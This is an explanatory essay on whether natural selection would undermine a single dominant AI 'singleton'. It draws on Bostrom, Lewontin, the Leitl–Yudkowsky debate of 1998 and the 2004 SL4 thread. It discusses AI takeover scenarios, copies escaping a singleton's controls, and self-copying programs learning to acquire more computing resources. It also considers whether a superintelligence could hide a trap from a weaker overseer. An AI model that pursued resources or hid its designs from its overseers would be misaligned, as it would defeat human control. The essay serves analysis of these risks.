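# The evolutionary objection to a single dominant AI, and the replies to it

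## What a singleton is and how natural selection works

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that no rival can threaten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this sense in the 1990s, and the usual candidate is a superintelligent AI, a machine far more capable than any human. The evolutionary objection is that a singleton probably would not last, and might never form, because natural selection would continue. Agents better at spreading and gathering resources would keep appearing, either outside the ruling agency or among its own parts, and would eventually outgrow it.

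### One agency at the top

The word "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a political singleton by two powers held by the agency at the top. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

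A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were close enough to reach it. But the universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Singletons include more than world governments. Bostrom's examples are a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine (provided that nothing else is strong enough to thwart its plans), and an "upload" (a human mind copied into a computer) that has enhanced itself to superintelligence and taken over the world. A singleton doesn't need anyone in charge. Suppose the followers of a moral code give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people follow the code and can check on one another easily enough, the rest benefit from joining, and the code spreads to everybody. If the code is also detailed enough to make the whole world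 act in a coordinated, goal-directed way, then the world has become a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

A singleton could be a single mind or a uniform society, but it could also contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it does. A superintelligent singleton might stay out of daily life almost entirely and only enforce a few background conditions, such as security. It might even run evolutionary algorithms internally if more diversity served its ends. So even if a world of identical copies would be fragile, that is an objection only to singletons that consist of identical copies.

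Bostrom says all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each party gains by pressing on. Arms races are one example. Another is a race to colonize space that uses up the resources the colonists are competing for, which the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts without a singleton. Bostrom also includes evolution on his list. Nothing guarantees that evolutionary pressure pushes in a good direction, and a singleton could deliberately change which traits are advantageous. He therefore counts control over selection among the benefits of a singleton, while the objection is that a singleton would lack this control.

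An agency is a singleton only while it holds supremacy, so one that loses it to a faster-growing offshoot has stopped being a singleton. Describing such a fall therefore doesn't refute the concept. The dispute is about whether anything would ever meet the definition, and for how long.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He thinks this is more likely true than not, though he calls the question open and gives no probability.

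His first reason is historical. Human beings have gone from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently to regional alliances and various bodies of international governance. If this trend continued, it would end in a single unit. The trend is suggestive, but a critic can accept it and still doubt the last step, because every earlier merger left rivals outside. When bands merged into a chiefdom, for example, there were other chiefdoms next door. The final merger would leave no rivals, and there is no historical example of that.

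His second reason is technology. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI would all make a singleton easier to set up. But widespread cryptography might make it harder, at least for the kinds that rely on strong central control. In the case that matters most for AI, a single actor gets a decisive lead through a breakthrough in machine intelligence or molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), then uses that lead to stop anyone else from catching up.

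A singleton could also come about by consent. If the coordination problems are real and get worse, support for solving them might grow. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. Bostrom also grants that if a singleton's disadvantages would outweigh its benefits, enlightened resistance might prevent one.

None of this shows that a singleton would last, and Bostrom's position on that point softened. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, a message to an internet mailing list, had put forward a "singleton thesis" on which a *permanent* singleton would form in the "non-distant future". By 2005 his hypothesis included neither permanence nor a near date. He wrote only that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies developed in a way that let it prevent internal challenges.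 Showing that every singleton eventually breaks up would therefore refute the 1998 thesis but not the 2005 hypothesis, which requires only that a singleton form.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The biological half of the objection rests on an abstract account of natural selection, one that applies to far more than plants and animals. The version that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes as perhaps the most commonly cited comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

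1. Individuals in a population differ from one another in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

In short: variation, differences in fitness, and heredity. While the three hold, the population will evolve.

The list does not include DNA. Lewontin pointed out that offspring could just as well resemble their parents because of culture, and that the conditions apply equally to genes, organisms, populations, species and even the molecules that preceded life. This generality lets people extend the argument to companies or to computer programs that copy themselves.

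Natural selection does not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria share a flask with more nutrient broth than they can use, and one divides faster than the other, the faster strain will make up a growing share of the bacteria. A singleton therefore could not end selection merely by making everyone rich.

Lewontin described a laboratory case that shows how little natural selection requires. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and it copied some of the mutant molecules faster than the original. One mutant resisted a chemical that inhibits copying. With the inhibitor in the mixture, the original doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutants to originals grows about 1,400-fold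 in 41 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Fitness depends on the environment, so whoever controls the environment has some control over which variants are fit.

Lewontin's later wording, from 1985, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, calls the conditions "necessary as well as sufficient". The word "necessary" helps defenders of a singleton, because it means that selection cannot occur if copies never vary, if variants cannot pass on their differences, or if those differences do not affect how fast the variants spread.

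### The arithmetic of a small advantage

The objection gets much of its force from compounding. Suppose a variant leaves 1 + s copies for every copy that the rest of the population leaves, where s is its fitness advantage (so s = 0.01 means one per cent). Take the odds of the variant against the rest, that is, the number of variants divided by the number of everything else. Each generation the top of that fraction grows 1 + s times as much as the bottom, so the odds multiply by 1 + s. After t generations:

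odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 + s)^t

If the variant starts at one in a million, its odds must grow about a millionfold to reach 1, when it makes up half the population. With an advantage of s per generation, this takes t generations, where (1 + s)^t is about a million, so t = log(1,000,000) / log(1 + s). That is about 1,390 generations for an advantage of 1% and about 145 for 10%.

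The growth is hard to see for most of this time. With the 1% advantage, the variant takes some 695 generations to reach one in a thousand, and about as many again to reach one in two. Perry Metzger, who argued the objection in a later round of the debate, had this in mind when he wrote of a "compound interest effect" (Metzger (2004), in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*).

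Real advantages can be far larger. Lewontin reported that in evening primroses, pollen with one version of a gene beats pollen with the other version by 2.7 to 1. If nothing opposed it, this advantage would cut the losing version's frequency by a factor of ten in 2.3 generations.

The formula measures time in generations, and the length of a generation depends on what is reproducing. If a generation lasts 25 years, 1,390 of them take nearly 35,000 years, but if it lasts one day, they take less than four years. This is one reason the argument looks more urgent for software than for people.

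The formula assumes that s stays constant, that the variant does not die out by chance while it is still rare, and that nobody notices it and intervenes. The first assumption often fails in nature. Lewontin's example is the self-sterility genes of tobacco plants, where the success of a pollen grain depends on the genes of the flower it lands on. Selection drives all versions of these genes towards equal frequency and keeps them there, so no version takes over. Anyone who applies the formula to a singleton therefore has to argue that the variant's advantage would stay constant and that the singleton would not intervene.

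### Selection from outside and from inside

Selection could act on a ruling power externally or internally. External selection happens among independent powers, such as states, firms or AI systems, that compete so that some grow and others shrink. Internal selection happens among the agents, copies or parts inside one power. A singleton by definition faces no external selection, since it has no independent rivals, but it may face a lot of internal selection. In 1998, Bostrom objected to the suggestion that a singleton implies an absence of competition, writing that internally it could choose to embody "a tooth-and-claw ecology". His definition at the time ruled out only external competition, while the 2005 version also mentions internal threats.

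Biology has many examples of the internal kind, including tumours. In a healthy body, as Lewontin described it, damage to a tissue makes certain cells divide faster until the repair is complete. In a cancer, that feedback has broken, and the fast-dividing cells crowd out the normal ones. Similarly, certain chromosomes end up in more than their fair share of sperm or eggs, regardless of the effect on the animal that carries them.

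The two kinds of selection often oppose each other. One of Lewontin's examples is a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* known as "red". Inside the cell, the mutant particle multiplies at the expense of the normal one. But a mould left with only mutant particles dies, which keeps the mutant from spreading through the whole species. Lewontin concluded that we should rarely find genes in nature that outcompete others inside the organism in this way unless selection at some higher level opposes them, because otherwise they would already have spread to every member of the population.

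The mould species survives its cheats because there are many moulds, and those with too many cheats die. A singleton lacks this protection because it is a population of one. If something inside it begins to spread at the expense of the whole, there is no healthier singleton to replace it, so it has to rely on its own controls, as a body relies on the feedback that keeps its cells in check. A defender of the singleton can answer that it would design those controls on purpose, whereas the body's controls came from blind selection. How well such controls could work is an engineering question that biology alone won't settle.

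Bostrom saw a related disadvantage of a singleton in human affairs. If a state stagnates today or adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, foreign technology gradually enters, and the example of happier countries encourages reformers. None of these would correct a bad singleton. He suggested that a good one might keep a range of societies within itself as a precaution. That would restore some benefits of competition but also give internal selection more variety to act on.

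Anyone who defends the singleton therefore has to deal with outside rivals and with variants among the AI's own copies as separate problems. A dominant AI could still face variants among its copies even if it could keep every outside rival down, and a perfect method of keeping copies faithful wouldn't stop an AI from losing to a competitor before it became dominant.

### The Extropians list and SL4

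Much of the early argument took place by email among a fairly small group. The Extropians list grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow launched in 1988. According to Bostrom's *A history of transhumanist thought*, they coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. *The Politics of Transhumanism* dates the list to 1991, slightly before the institute. More (2001) confirmed in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation* that Metzger started the list.

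Its members included Bostrom, Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the cryptographer Hal Finney and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a 2026 post announcing a searchable archive, also lists Wei Dai, Nick Szabo, Marvin Minsky and Julian Assange, citing Wikipedia.

These people took for granted much that outsiders would have disputed. They routinely discussed molecular nanotechnology, uploading and superintelligence, and tended to start from what would follow if these worked. Bostrom's history describes the early movement as clearly libertarian in flavour. One of the founding extropian principles was "spontaneous order", meaning decentralized and voluntary coordination, though More later replaced it with "open society". Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, named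 "anarchocapitalistic ethics" among the list's favourite subjects. A proposal for a single agency at the top of the world was bound to meet resistance there. That doesn't make the evolutionary objection wrong, but it may help explain why people raised it so readily.

Yudkowsky announced a separate mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity, roughly the point at which machines or enhanced minds surpass human intelligence and change becomes very hard to foresee. He reported three standing complaints about the Extropians list: too little practical discussion, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. The new list was for projects and business, and under its rules philosophy and ethics belonged on the Extropians list.

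SL4, a forum for the more theoretical side of the subject, followed within a year. Its first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, some months before Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The name stands for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that a person's shock level was supposed to measure which future technologies they could take in stride; someone at level two could consider galactic exploration "without turning a hair". In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) warned newcomers that SL4 had a moderator and was meant for advanced topics rather than "rehashing the basics".

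Metzger made his case about compound interest on SL4 in January 2004, when the objection was at least five years old. Yudkowsky had argued about it on the Extropians list in November 1998 with Eugene Leitl, another regular.

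## The objection as it was argued in 1998

Bostrom was still working out what he meant by a singleton when the argument about it began. In September 1998 he told the Extropians list that it was a power with no external competition, limited only by physical nature and the standards it set for itself. Two months later he was "still looking for a really good definition", but he said the concept had more to do with global efficiency than with having a single mind. The wasteful race to colonize space that Hanson had modelled therefore could not happen under a singleton. The concept left open what the efficiency was for, so a singleton might, for example, aim to let humans and their enhanced successors pursue their own goals without coercion.

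A singleton can fit the September description without fitting the November one. Suppose it lets its inhabitants fight over land and energy. No outsider competes with it, so it fits the September definition, but if the fighting wastes most of the land and energy, it is hardly efficient. Bostrom's 2005 definition requires supremacy and control but not efficiency. That makes the objection harder to prove, because an objector now has to show that internal selection would end the agency's supremacy, not just that it would cause waste.

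Peter McCluskey, another member of the list, thought "noncoercive world government" was a good name for what Bostrom had described. He suggested that the phrase sounded odd because Bostrom wanted things that are hard to have at once. Bostrom answered that people can live without coercion and still not get everything they want. If they were uploads, for example, the singleton could arrange their world so that nobody was physically able to attack anyone else, steal, or forcibly keep others from joining a community they liked. Hanson said that, in economic terms, Bostrom seemed to be talking about Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Such a system could be described as optimizing something, rather than as a set of agents in conflict.

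Bostrom's example shows how a singleton might stop some kinds of internal selection without police. Theft and violence would give no advantage because they would be impossible. Other ways of spreading would still work, though. An upload that copied itself more often than its neighbours, and paid for the computers its copies ran on, would make up a growing share of the population. To prevent that, the singleton would have to limit copying, and an upload that wanted a thousand copies of itself might well consider the limit coercive.

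### Predicting minds that nobody understands

Some people on the list doubted that anyone could say anything useful about such a world, because posthumans might be as far beyond us as we are beyond insects. Hal Finney challenged this analogy in a message he posted in July 1998 and again in September. He granted that insects don't understand people, but argued that their instincts amount to a rough model of the world with people in it. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and usually get away, while lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive around people. Finney thought we might likewise be able to predict a few things about beings far beyond us, perhaps by using Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution.

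Selection is a good candidate for predicting how superintelligent agents will behave because it doesn't require knowing what they are thinking. If some kinds of agents spread faster than others, they will be more common later, whatever their reasons. But Finney's analogy leaves out that butterflies acquired their model of large animals because those that ignored large animals left fewer offspring. Humans have no such history with superintelligence, so we would have to rely on theory. The theory only helps if we already know that selection will operate, which is the point in dispute.

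Leitl, who later made the boldest evolutionary forecast on the list, was at first hostile to forecasting. In *Re: The Singularity*, Leitl (1998) told Hanson that it was dangerous even to assume that people could make useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth, because this gave them the illusion that they could plan. Two days later he was speculating himself, though he did not claim to know what selection would favour. He said evolution might end in "Gray Goo", a replicator of the smallest possible size, so successful that nothing much more complex could evolve, or it might produce individuals on the scale of stars.

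### Leitl against Yudkowsky

The dispute began with the question of how many copies of each program a superintelligence should keep. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SI: Singleton and programming*, guessed that it would not duplicate anything if it cared about efficiency. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, objected that a system with one copy of each algorithm is in trouble when that copy breaks, and that nature contains no monoliths. Yudkowsky asked why the five billion human copies of the "walking algorithm" couldn't all fail in the same way. He preferred to have several different algorithms for the same job, and he thought that even for simple breakdowns five copies would do as well as five billion. He also claimed that ideal efficiency would require only one entity after the singularity, "among all the races of all the Universes".

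Sandberg replied that reality has a built-in bias towards whatever survives. Yudkowsky was not sure that evolution and singletons were compatible. Among separate civilizations, every superintelligence might behave the same way, which would leave no differences in success for selection to act on. Inside one superintelligence, evolution would have to work against the intelligent way to do things, or act on properties that the superintelligence didn't care about. He doubted that either would happen, but a defender of the singleton should worry about the second case, in which a variant spreads through a neglected property.

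Leitl answered the suggested incompatibility with "The worse for the singletons, then." He imagined that engineers would soon find simple, provably optimal computing hardware, and that an ecology would live on it, from crude self-copying patterns up to godlike intelligences. Population pressure would push the hardware outwards, turning more and more matter into circuitry, and the inhabitants would fill each new block immediately. New kinds of inhabitant would come from deliberate design as well as Darwinian evolution.

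He had a physical reason for expecting many inhabitants rather than one. Signals travel no faster than light, so a mind that waits for news from light-minutes away would be extremely slow compared with neighbours that think in nanoseconds. Competition would therefore keep individuals fairly compact. This is a decent argument against a single enormous mind, but Bostrom's singleton does not need one. A slow central authority could still rule fast subjects if it fixed the rules in advance and stationed an enforcer in every neighbourhood, provided the enforcers stayed faithful.

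Leitl also distrusted systems that people design, because he thought human engineering was brittle, whereas evolution produces robust, if imperfect, things. Yudkowsky had said that he would rather crash and have a small supervising program restore him from backups, using 1% of his resources, than go insane while devoting 75% to redundant processors. Leitl thought that a quick, evolved attacker would exploit some bug and then take over the victim, the supervisor and the backups. Sharing would make this worse. If everyone relies on the same module, anyone who breaks it gains enormously, and a single bug in it could kill everybody. The descendants of whoever had kept a sound module of their own would then take their place.

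Leitl extended this argument to a uniform civilization. He pointed out that humanity has not turned flies, bacteria and other people into identical copies of Yudkowsky, and he saw no reason why a virtual ecology would become uniform. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted back to him, Leitl argued that if someone did build a civilization of clones, part of one clone would sooner or later "grow frisky" and sweep through the others like a brush fire.

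Yudkowsky replied that he himself was not intelligent in the relevant sense, because the computing power he controlled was tiny compared with what it would take to simulate the evolution of life on Earth. This reply is reasonable for bacteria, which try out far more variations than any human can follow. It is less reassuring about variants inside a singleton, because they would run on the singleton's own hardware and might be about as clever as the parts that guard against them.

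The brush fire also threatens only a singleton made of clones, and Yudkowsky had already granted that identical systems can fail together. Using separate algorithms avoids this problem and need not set off selection. Suppose five different programs do the same calculation and vote on the answer, and a central process fixes their number at five. The programs differ, but none can leave more copies than the rest.

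### What each side assumed

Yudkowsky decided that the two of them were arguing from incompatible assumptions, and he wrote out three for each side. He attributed these to Leitl:

1. After the singularity there will be many entities with conflicting goals, and some may try to destroy or consume others.
2. In nearly every case evolution is the best way to make something robust and efficient, and any better method would turn out things with the same typical features.
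3. Intelligent design is inherently fragile, at every level of intelligence, because the failure or exploitation of one part destroys the whole.

Readers looking for the 1998 objection will probably find this list first, but all three premises are in Yudkowsky's words, as his summary of Leitl. Leitl's own message supports the part about conflict. The summary goes further than that message on evolution, because Leitl had named rational design as one of two sources of diversity. He came closer to the summary's view in other messages. He had welcomed hardware that evolves its own circuits because it removes the human programmer as a bottleneck, and in September 1999 he still held that human-coded AI "will never become relevant". His complaint about fragility was about the things that humans build. Yudkowsky added "at every level of intelligence", although Leitl's point about shared modules could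 also apply to a superintelligent designer.

Another member of the list thought Leitl was far too hopeful about evolution as a design method. Evolving a design takes a way to build or simulate a large population, mutations that are sometimes useful, and a test that weeds out the bad ones. Biotechnologists have all three when they evolve molecules, but ten thousand random changes to a processor design will produce ten thousand dead chips. In the AI systems that eventually succeeded, people design the overall structure of a network and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it. Leitl was right that these systems would not be hand-coded, but making them usually doesn't involve a population of competing designs.

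Yudkowsky argued that evolution is the best way to do something *without* intelligence, and that superintelligences "can walk all over evolution". He agreed that human designs are fragile, but blamed this on human limits. People think slowly and attend to one thing at a time, so they build long chains with no tolerance for faults. A superintelligence would not share those limits. This is plausible, but it only shows that a superintelligence would design better than we do, and Leitl's attackers would be superintelligent as well.

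### Moral convergence

Yudkowsky's remaining assumption was that morality is part of an objective reality, and that the goals of superintelligences would converge on it. He had written earlier in the exchange that goals converge at high levels of intelligence "just like pictures of the truth". If they did converge, nobody would compete after the singularity, because everybody would want the same things.

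For objective morality to end competition, as Yudkowsky inferred, superintelligences would have to want what is right as well as discover it. Discovering it doesn't guarantee wanting it, just as two astronomers can agree about the orbit of Mars without sharing an aim. In December 1998 Yudkowsky explained that he looked for a highest goal in pure logic because he did not trust the goals that evolution had built into people. That distrust is a reason to hope that superintelligences would converge on the same goal, but it isn't evidence that they would.

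Bostrom also challenged Yudkowsky's assumption that nobody yet knows what the objective morality is. Surely, he argued, everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If we also know that it would be good for people now alive to survive the singularity, then it might be right to postpone it by a year to improve their chances. Yudkowsky replied that if human survival does matter morally, the superintelligences will see this and act on it. If morality did not bind them, he admitted, "we have a REAL problem", and he saw no way to find out except to try.

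Yudkowsky later gave up this position. When the evolutionary objection came up again on SL4 in January 2004, he answered Metzger by listing the conditions that selection requires. In 1998 he had wondered whether the objective morality was physical, but in 2013 the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking quoted him as holding that what is right is "a logical thingy rather than a physical thingy", because no rearrangement of matter could make it good to slaughter babies. On the later view, there are still moral truths that nobody can alter, but a machine would not care about them just because they are true. By then he had long been arguing that a mind could be extremely intelligent and want almost anything. A defender of the singleton who accepts that needs another reason why its parts would not compete.

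### The premises and three versions

Combined with Lewontin's conditions, Leitl's case comes to this:

1. Advanced agents, or the parts of one advanced agent, will differ from one another.
2. They will pass some of these differences on to their copies or successors.
3. Some of the inherited differences will make an agent copy itself or gather resources faster than others.
4. Nobody, however intelligent, will reliably prevent such differences or remove them before they spread.
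5. A variant that keeps its advantage long enough will outgrow everything else, including any agency at the top.
6. Therefore a lasting singleton is unlikely.

Most of the disagreement is about whether a superintelligence could prevent or remove the dangerous variants. Leitl needed to show only that a superintelligence would occasionally let through a variant that could grow, not that evolution designs better than intelligence does. Yudkowsky could grant that evolution designs well and still deny that a superintelligence would give it the chance to work.

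The argument does not specify where the variants are, so it can support three different conclusions: that a singleton will never form, that outsiders will beat it, or that it will decay from within.

Leitl's ecology is mainly an argument that a singleton will never form. If many powers arise together and none stays ahead for long, no agency becomes dominant. But they may not arise together. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, expected the first superintelligence to be a collaboration between one human and one computer. It could rapidly improve its computer half, so he saw no reason to assume that a second would exist before it took over the world.

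Competition can also end with a winner. Bostrom's *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) tells a story, "somewhat ludicrous" by his own account, in which every civilization like ours gives rise to one of two religions. Whichever one appears inspires enough zeal and cohesion to dominate its culture. It then uses drugs and implanted electrodes to keep believers and gain converts, and these methods work better as it grows stronger. The religion wins through selection and then puts an end to it. So someone who thinks competition will prevent a singleton also has to explain why no power ever wins for good, and the closest Leitl's posts come to an explanation is the speed of light.

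The claim that outsiders will beat a singleton fails in most cases under either of Bostrom's definitions, because an agency that an independent rival on Earth can overthrow was never a singleton.

Aliens are the main exception. A power could be supreme for a million years over everything within its reach, and then meet a civilization that had been too far away to matter. Escaped colonies are another exception, though they start out under the singleton's control. Bostrom's 1997 essay mentions that Carl Sagan, William Newman and Hugo de Garis worried that self-copying space probes might mutate and turn on the planet that sent them, "like a cosmic cancer". The attack would come from outside, but only after the singleton had lost control of its own machines.

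Yudkowsky doubted that selection would have much to act on even among aliens. There might be one best strategy, such as expanding in all directions at the speed of light, and every superintelligence would find it. Some would still gain more territory because they started earlier or had emptier space around them, but such luck counts as selection only if the successful pass on whatever made them successful. Yudkowsky did allow an exception for contests like the one between germs and immune systems, where being different may be an advantage simply because opponents have not prepared for it. If so, there is no single best strategy to converge on.

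Without aliens or runaway colonies, an objector has to argue either that no singleton will form or that one will decay from within, which is the brush fire argument again.

### The logarithm reply

Yudkowsky restated the brush-fire argument before he answered it. In his restatement, if a civilization tolerates any error, whether from meteors or from programming that cuts corners, and is big enough, say 10^30 calculations per second, then error alone will eventually produce a "voracious subprocess". The civilization needs internal defences, but these can mutate too, and in the end everything ends up like Tierra, a computer world built by the biologist Thomas Ray in which self-copying code competes for memory and processor time.

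He replied that the complexity of the worst attacker that mutation can produce grows only as the logarithm of computing power. The necessary defence would therefore grow just as slowly, and would not be a serious problem "in the absence of deliberate attack".

He gave no derivation, but a simple model produces the same result. Suppose that errors write random strings of bits, and that one particular string of L bits would be a working attacker. A random string of this length has a 1 in 2^L chance of being the right one. After N tries the expected number of attackers is N / 2^L, which reaches 1 when

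L = log₂ N

For N = 10^30 tries, this gives about 100 bits. Squaring the number of tries, to 10^60, only doubles the length to about 200 bits. A civilization that made 10^30 tries every second for a billion years would reach about 154 bits, roughly the information in 19 characters of text, which is too little for blind error of this sort to produce anything clever.

But errors usually alter something that already works. A tumour cell can already divide and only has to lose the controls on division. Likewise, if a singleton contains programs that can copy themselves, a very small error might delete the limit on how often one of them does so. That program would then be an attacker with all its original abilities. The logarithm limits the size of the error but does little to limit how capable the damaged program will be.

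The model also assumes that every try starts afresh, whereas selection keeps partial successes. Hitting 100 particular bits in one go takes about 1.3 × 10^30 tries. But if the attacker can develop in ten steps of 10 bits, and each step helps it spread enough to supply plenty of copies for the next, each step takes about 1,000 tries and the whole sequence about 10,000. Real cases would rarely be so favourable to the attacker, and a singleton that wiped out every variant after its first step would restore the original odds. However, a variant's first steps may be hard to notice while it is still rare. The logarithm is therefore a good guide only to what error can do before selection begins.

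The number of errors grows in proportion to the number of operations. If one operation in 10^40 goes dangerously wrong, a civilization that performs 10^30 operations a second will have an accident about every 317 years. At 10^40 operations a second, it will have about one every second. These accidents needn't be fatal, since each part could carry its own guard, but defence would then take a fixed share of the civilization's resources and grow as fast as the civilization does.

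Random faults are the easiest kind to deal with. Bostrom thought that redundancy could, in principle, make a space probe's expected working life as long as one liked, and error-correcting codes do something similar for stored information. Design mistakes are harder to deal with because every copy contains them. To guard against them, he suggested many back-up systems, each designed independently, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea of using separate algorithms for the same job.

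Yudkowsky excluded deliberate attack because he did not believe that it would happen. If all superintelligences want the same thing, none of them has a reason to attack. The logarithm reply therefore depended on moral convergence, which he later gave up. His view that intelligence far outperforms evolution's blind search weakens the reply further, because it implies that an intelligent attacker would far outperform the attackers that blind search would find. An agent that plans its attack does not have to wait for 2^L accidents, so the logarithm does not limit how complex the attack can be.

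Yudkowsky came nearest to discussing such an attack when he and Leitl were discussing *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a novel by Vernor Vinge in which an evil superintelligence hides a trap inside an ordinary-looking machine. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind with 10^70 calculations per second could not hide something in a billion-byte design from a mind with 10^40. He thought the weaker mind would become suspicious as soon as it noticed a part of the design it did not understand. But he said that he could not prove this, and he made an exception for a mind that accepts parts it does not understand because analysing everything would take too much effort. Leitl had just reminded him that evolved circuits are often compact, efficient and completely opaque to the people who use them.

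Programs can also change through learning, without random error or hostile intent. A program that learns from experience alters itself as it works and keeps whatever seems to succeed, as selection does. Suppose a singleton sends a million copies of a program to a million different places, and some of them learn to put more effort into acquiring computers because that has helped them finish their tasks. Comparing the copies with the original would show that all of them had changed, because all of them had learned, and the singleton would still have to work out which changes were dangerous.

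## Whether natural selection would act on advanced AI

By January 2004 Yudkowsky had a reply to the objection that did not depend on morality. In an SL4 thread titled "Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence", he argued that natural selection needs many things to be true at once. Metzger had said that getting rid of selection was "like trying to get rid of gravitation". He thought there would be selection pressure wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky wanted a good deal more:

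1. Resources are limited.
2. Frequent deaths free up resources.
3. There are several competing types with heritable characteristics.
4. Those characteristics vary substantially.
5. Reproductive fitness also varies substantially.
6. The heritable characteristics correlate with fitness.
7. All this continues for many generations.

Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection. Yudkowsky's list is longer partly because he was asking when selection pressure becomes "noticeable", and selection can be real but far too weak to matter. Metzger agreed with Yudkowsky about limited resources but disputed nearly everything else.

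### Metzger's answers

On death, Metzger pointed out that many single-celled organisms have no appreciable limit on their life span and still evolve. This isn't a very good example, because a bacterium that never ages can still starve or catch a virus. A better example is a flask with more broth than its bacteria can use, where the strain that reproduces faster becomes a larger share of the population even if nothing dies.

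But the supply of matter limits growth. The descendants of a replicator with the mass of a bacterium would together reach the mass of the Earth after about 132 doublings. If a variant leaves 1% more copies than the rest at each doubling, its numbers relative to the rest grow less than fourfold over those doublings. With a 10% advantage, they grow about 290,000-fold. After that, a variant can spread only if others give up their matter. So Yudkowsky was right that small advantages need frequent deaths to spread far, but large ones can spread far without them.

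Metzger also expected deaths to remain frequent, especially when "less prepared entities meet more prepared ones". This is quite plausible for software, since a program dies in the relevant sense whenever its computer starts running something else. That might happen constantly in a multipolar world, whereas the agency at the top of a singleton could decide how often it happens and to which programs.

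Metzger said that any change at all creates different classes of competitors. As stated, that is wrong, because some changes are not inherited. A robot with a dented arm differs from other robots, but if it builds its successors from the original blueprint, their arms won't be dented.

His argument about variation was stronger. He expected variation to arise over time, and thought that different experiences alone could give some entities an advantage. If someone copies the more successful of two learning programs along with everything it has learned, its experience becomes heritable, unlike most of an animal's.

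He was also right that differences in fitness needn't be large, since small advantages compound. However, a new variant has to survive long enough to benefit. In the standard model from population genetics, a single mutant with a small advantage s has only about a 2s chance of escaping early extinction. Out of 100 mutants with a 3% advantage, about 94 disappear by chance.

Metzger's weakest answer was about the correlation between a characteristic and how many copies an agent leaves. He granted that it was crucial "in the DNA world", but thought it would matter less once entities designed their descendants instead of relying on blind mutation. Design changes where the variation comes from, but selection still cannot make a characteristic more common without that correlation. Perhaps he meant that good designers would create the correlation on purpose, by giving their descendants whatever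 helps them spread. Some might, depending on what they want.

He asked how many generations counted as "many", and mentioned the Russian experiments on domesticating wild animals as a case of astounding change within about a dozen. He presumably meant the foxes that the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding in the 1950s. Strong selection can work that fast. But Belyaev's team chose the tamest foxes to breed, so the example also shows an intelligent breeder steering selection towards docility.

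Yudkowsky added that natural selection needs variation and uses it up. Metzger answered that he saw billions of species. But Yudkowsky's point holds within a single population, because once every member has the best available version of a gene, selection on that gene stops until a new version appears. The number of species has little bearing on this, since separate species adapt to different conditions and mostly don't exchange genes.

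Metzger expected intelligence to guide much of future design change, while competition for limited resources kept up the selection pressure. An equation that separates intelligent design changes from selection makes it easier to discuss whether the two would push in the same direction.

### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published the equation in 1970. It gives the change in the average value of any trait from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version that suits programs that copy themselves. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

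change in average z = Cov(f/F, z) + E(z′ − z)

The symbols mean the following:

- z is the value of the trait in a given agent, such as the share of its effort that it spends on acquiring computers.
- f is the agent's fitness, here the number of copies it leaves.
- F is the average fitness of the whole population, so f/F is the agent's fitness relative to the average.
- Cov is the covariance, which is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive if agents with a high z tend to leave more copies.
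- z′ is the average value of the trait among the agent's copies, so z′ − z is the change between parent and copy.
- E is an average over the parents in which each parent counts in proportion to the copies it leaves.

The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures transmission, meaning whatever happens to the trait during copying.

Suppose half the programs in a population spend 10% of their effort on acquiring computers and leave one copy each, while the other half spend 30% and leave 1.2 copies on average. The average effort is 20% and the average fitness is 1.1. If copying is perfect, the transmission term is zero, and the covariance term raises the average effort to about 20.9% in one generation. After 25 generations, about 99% of the programs will spend 30%.

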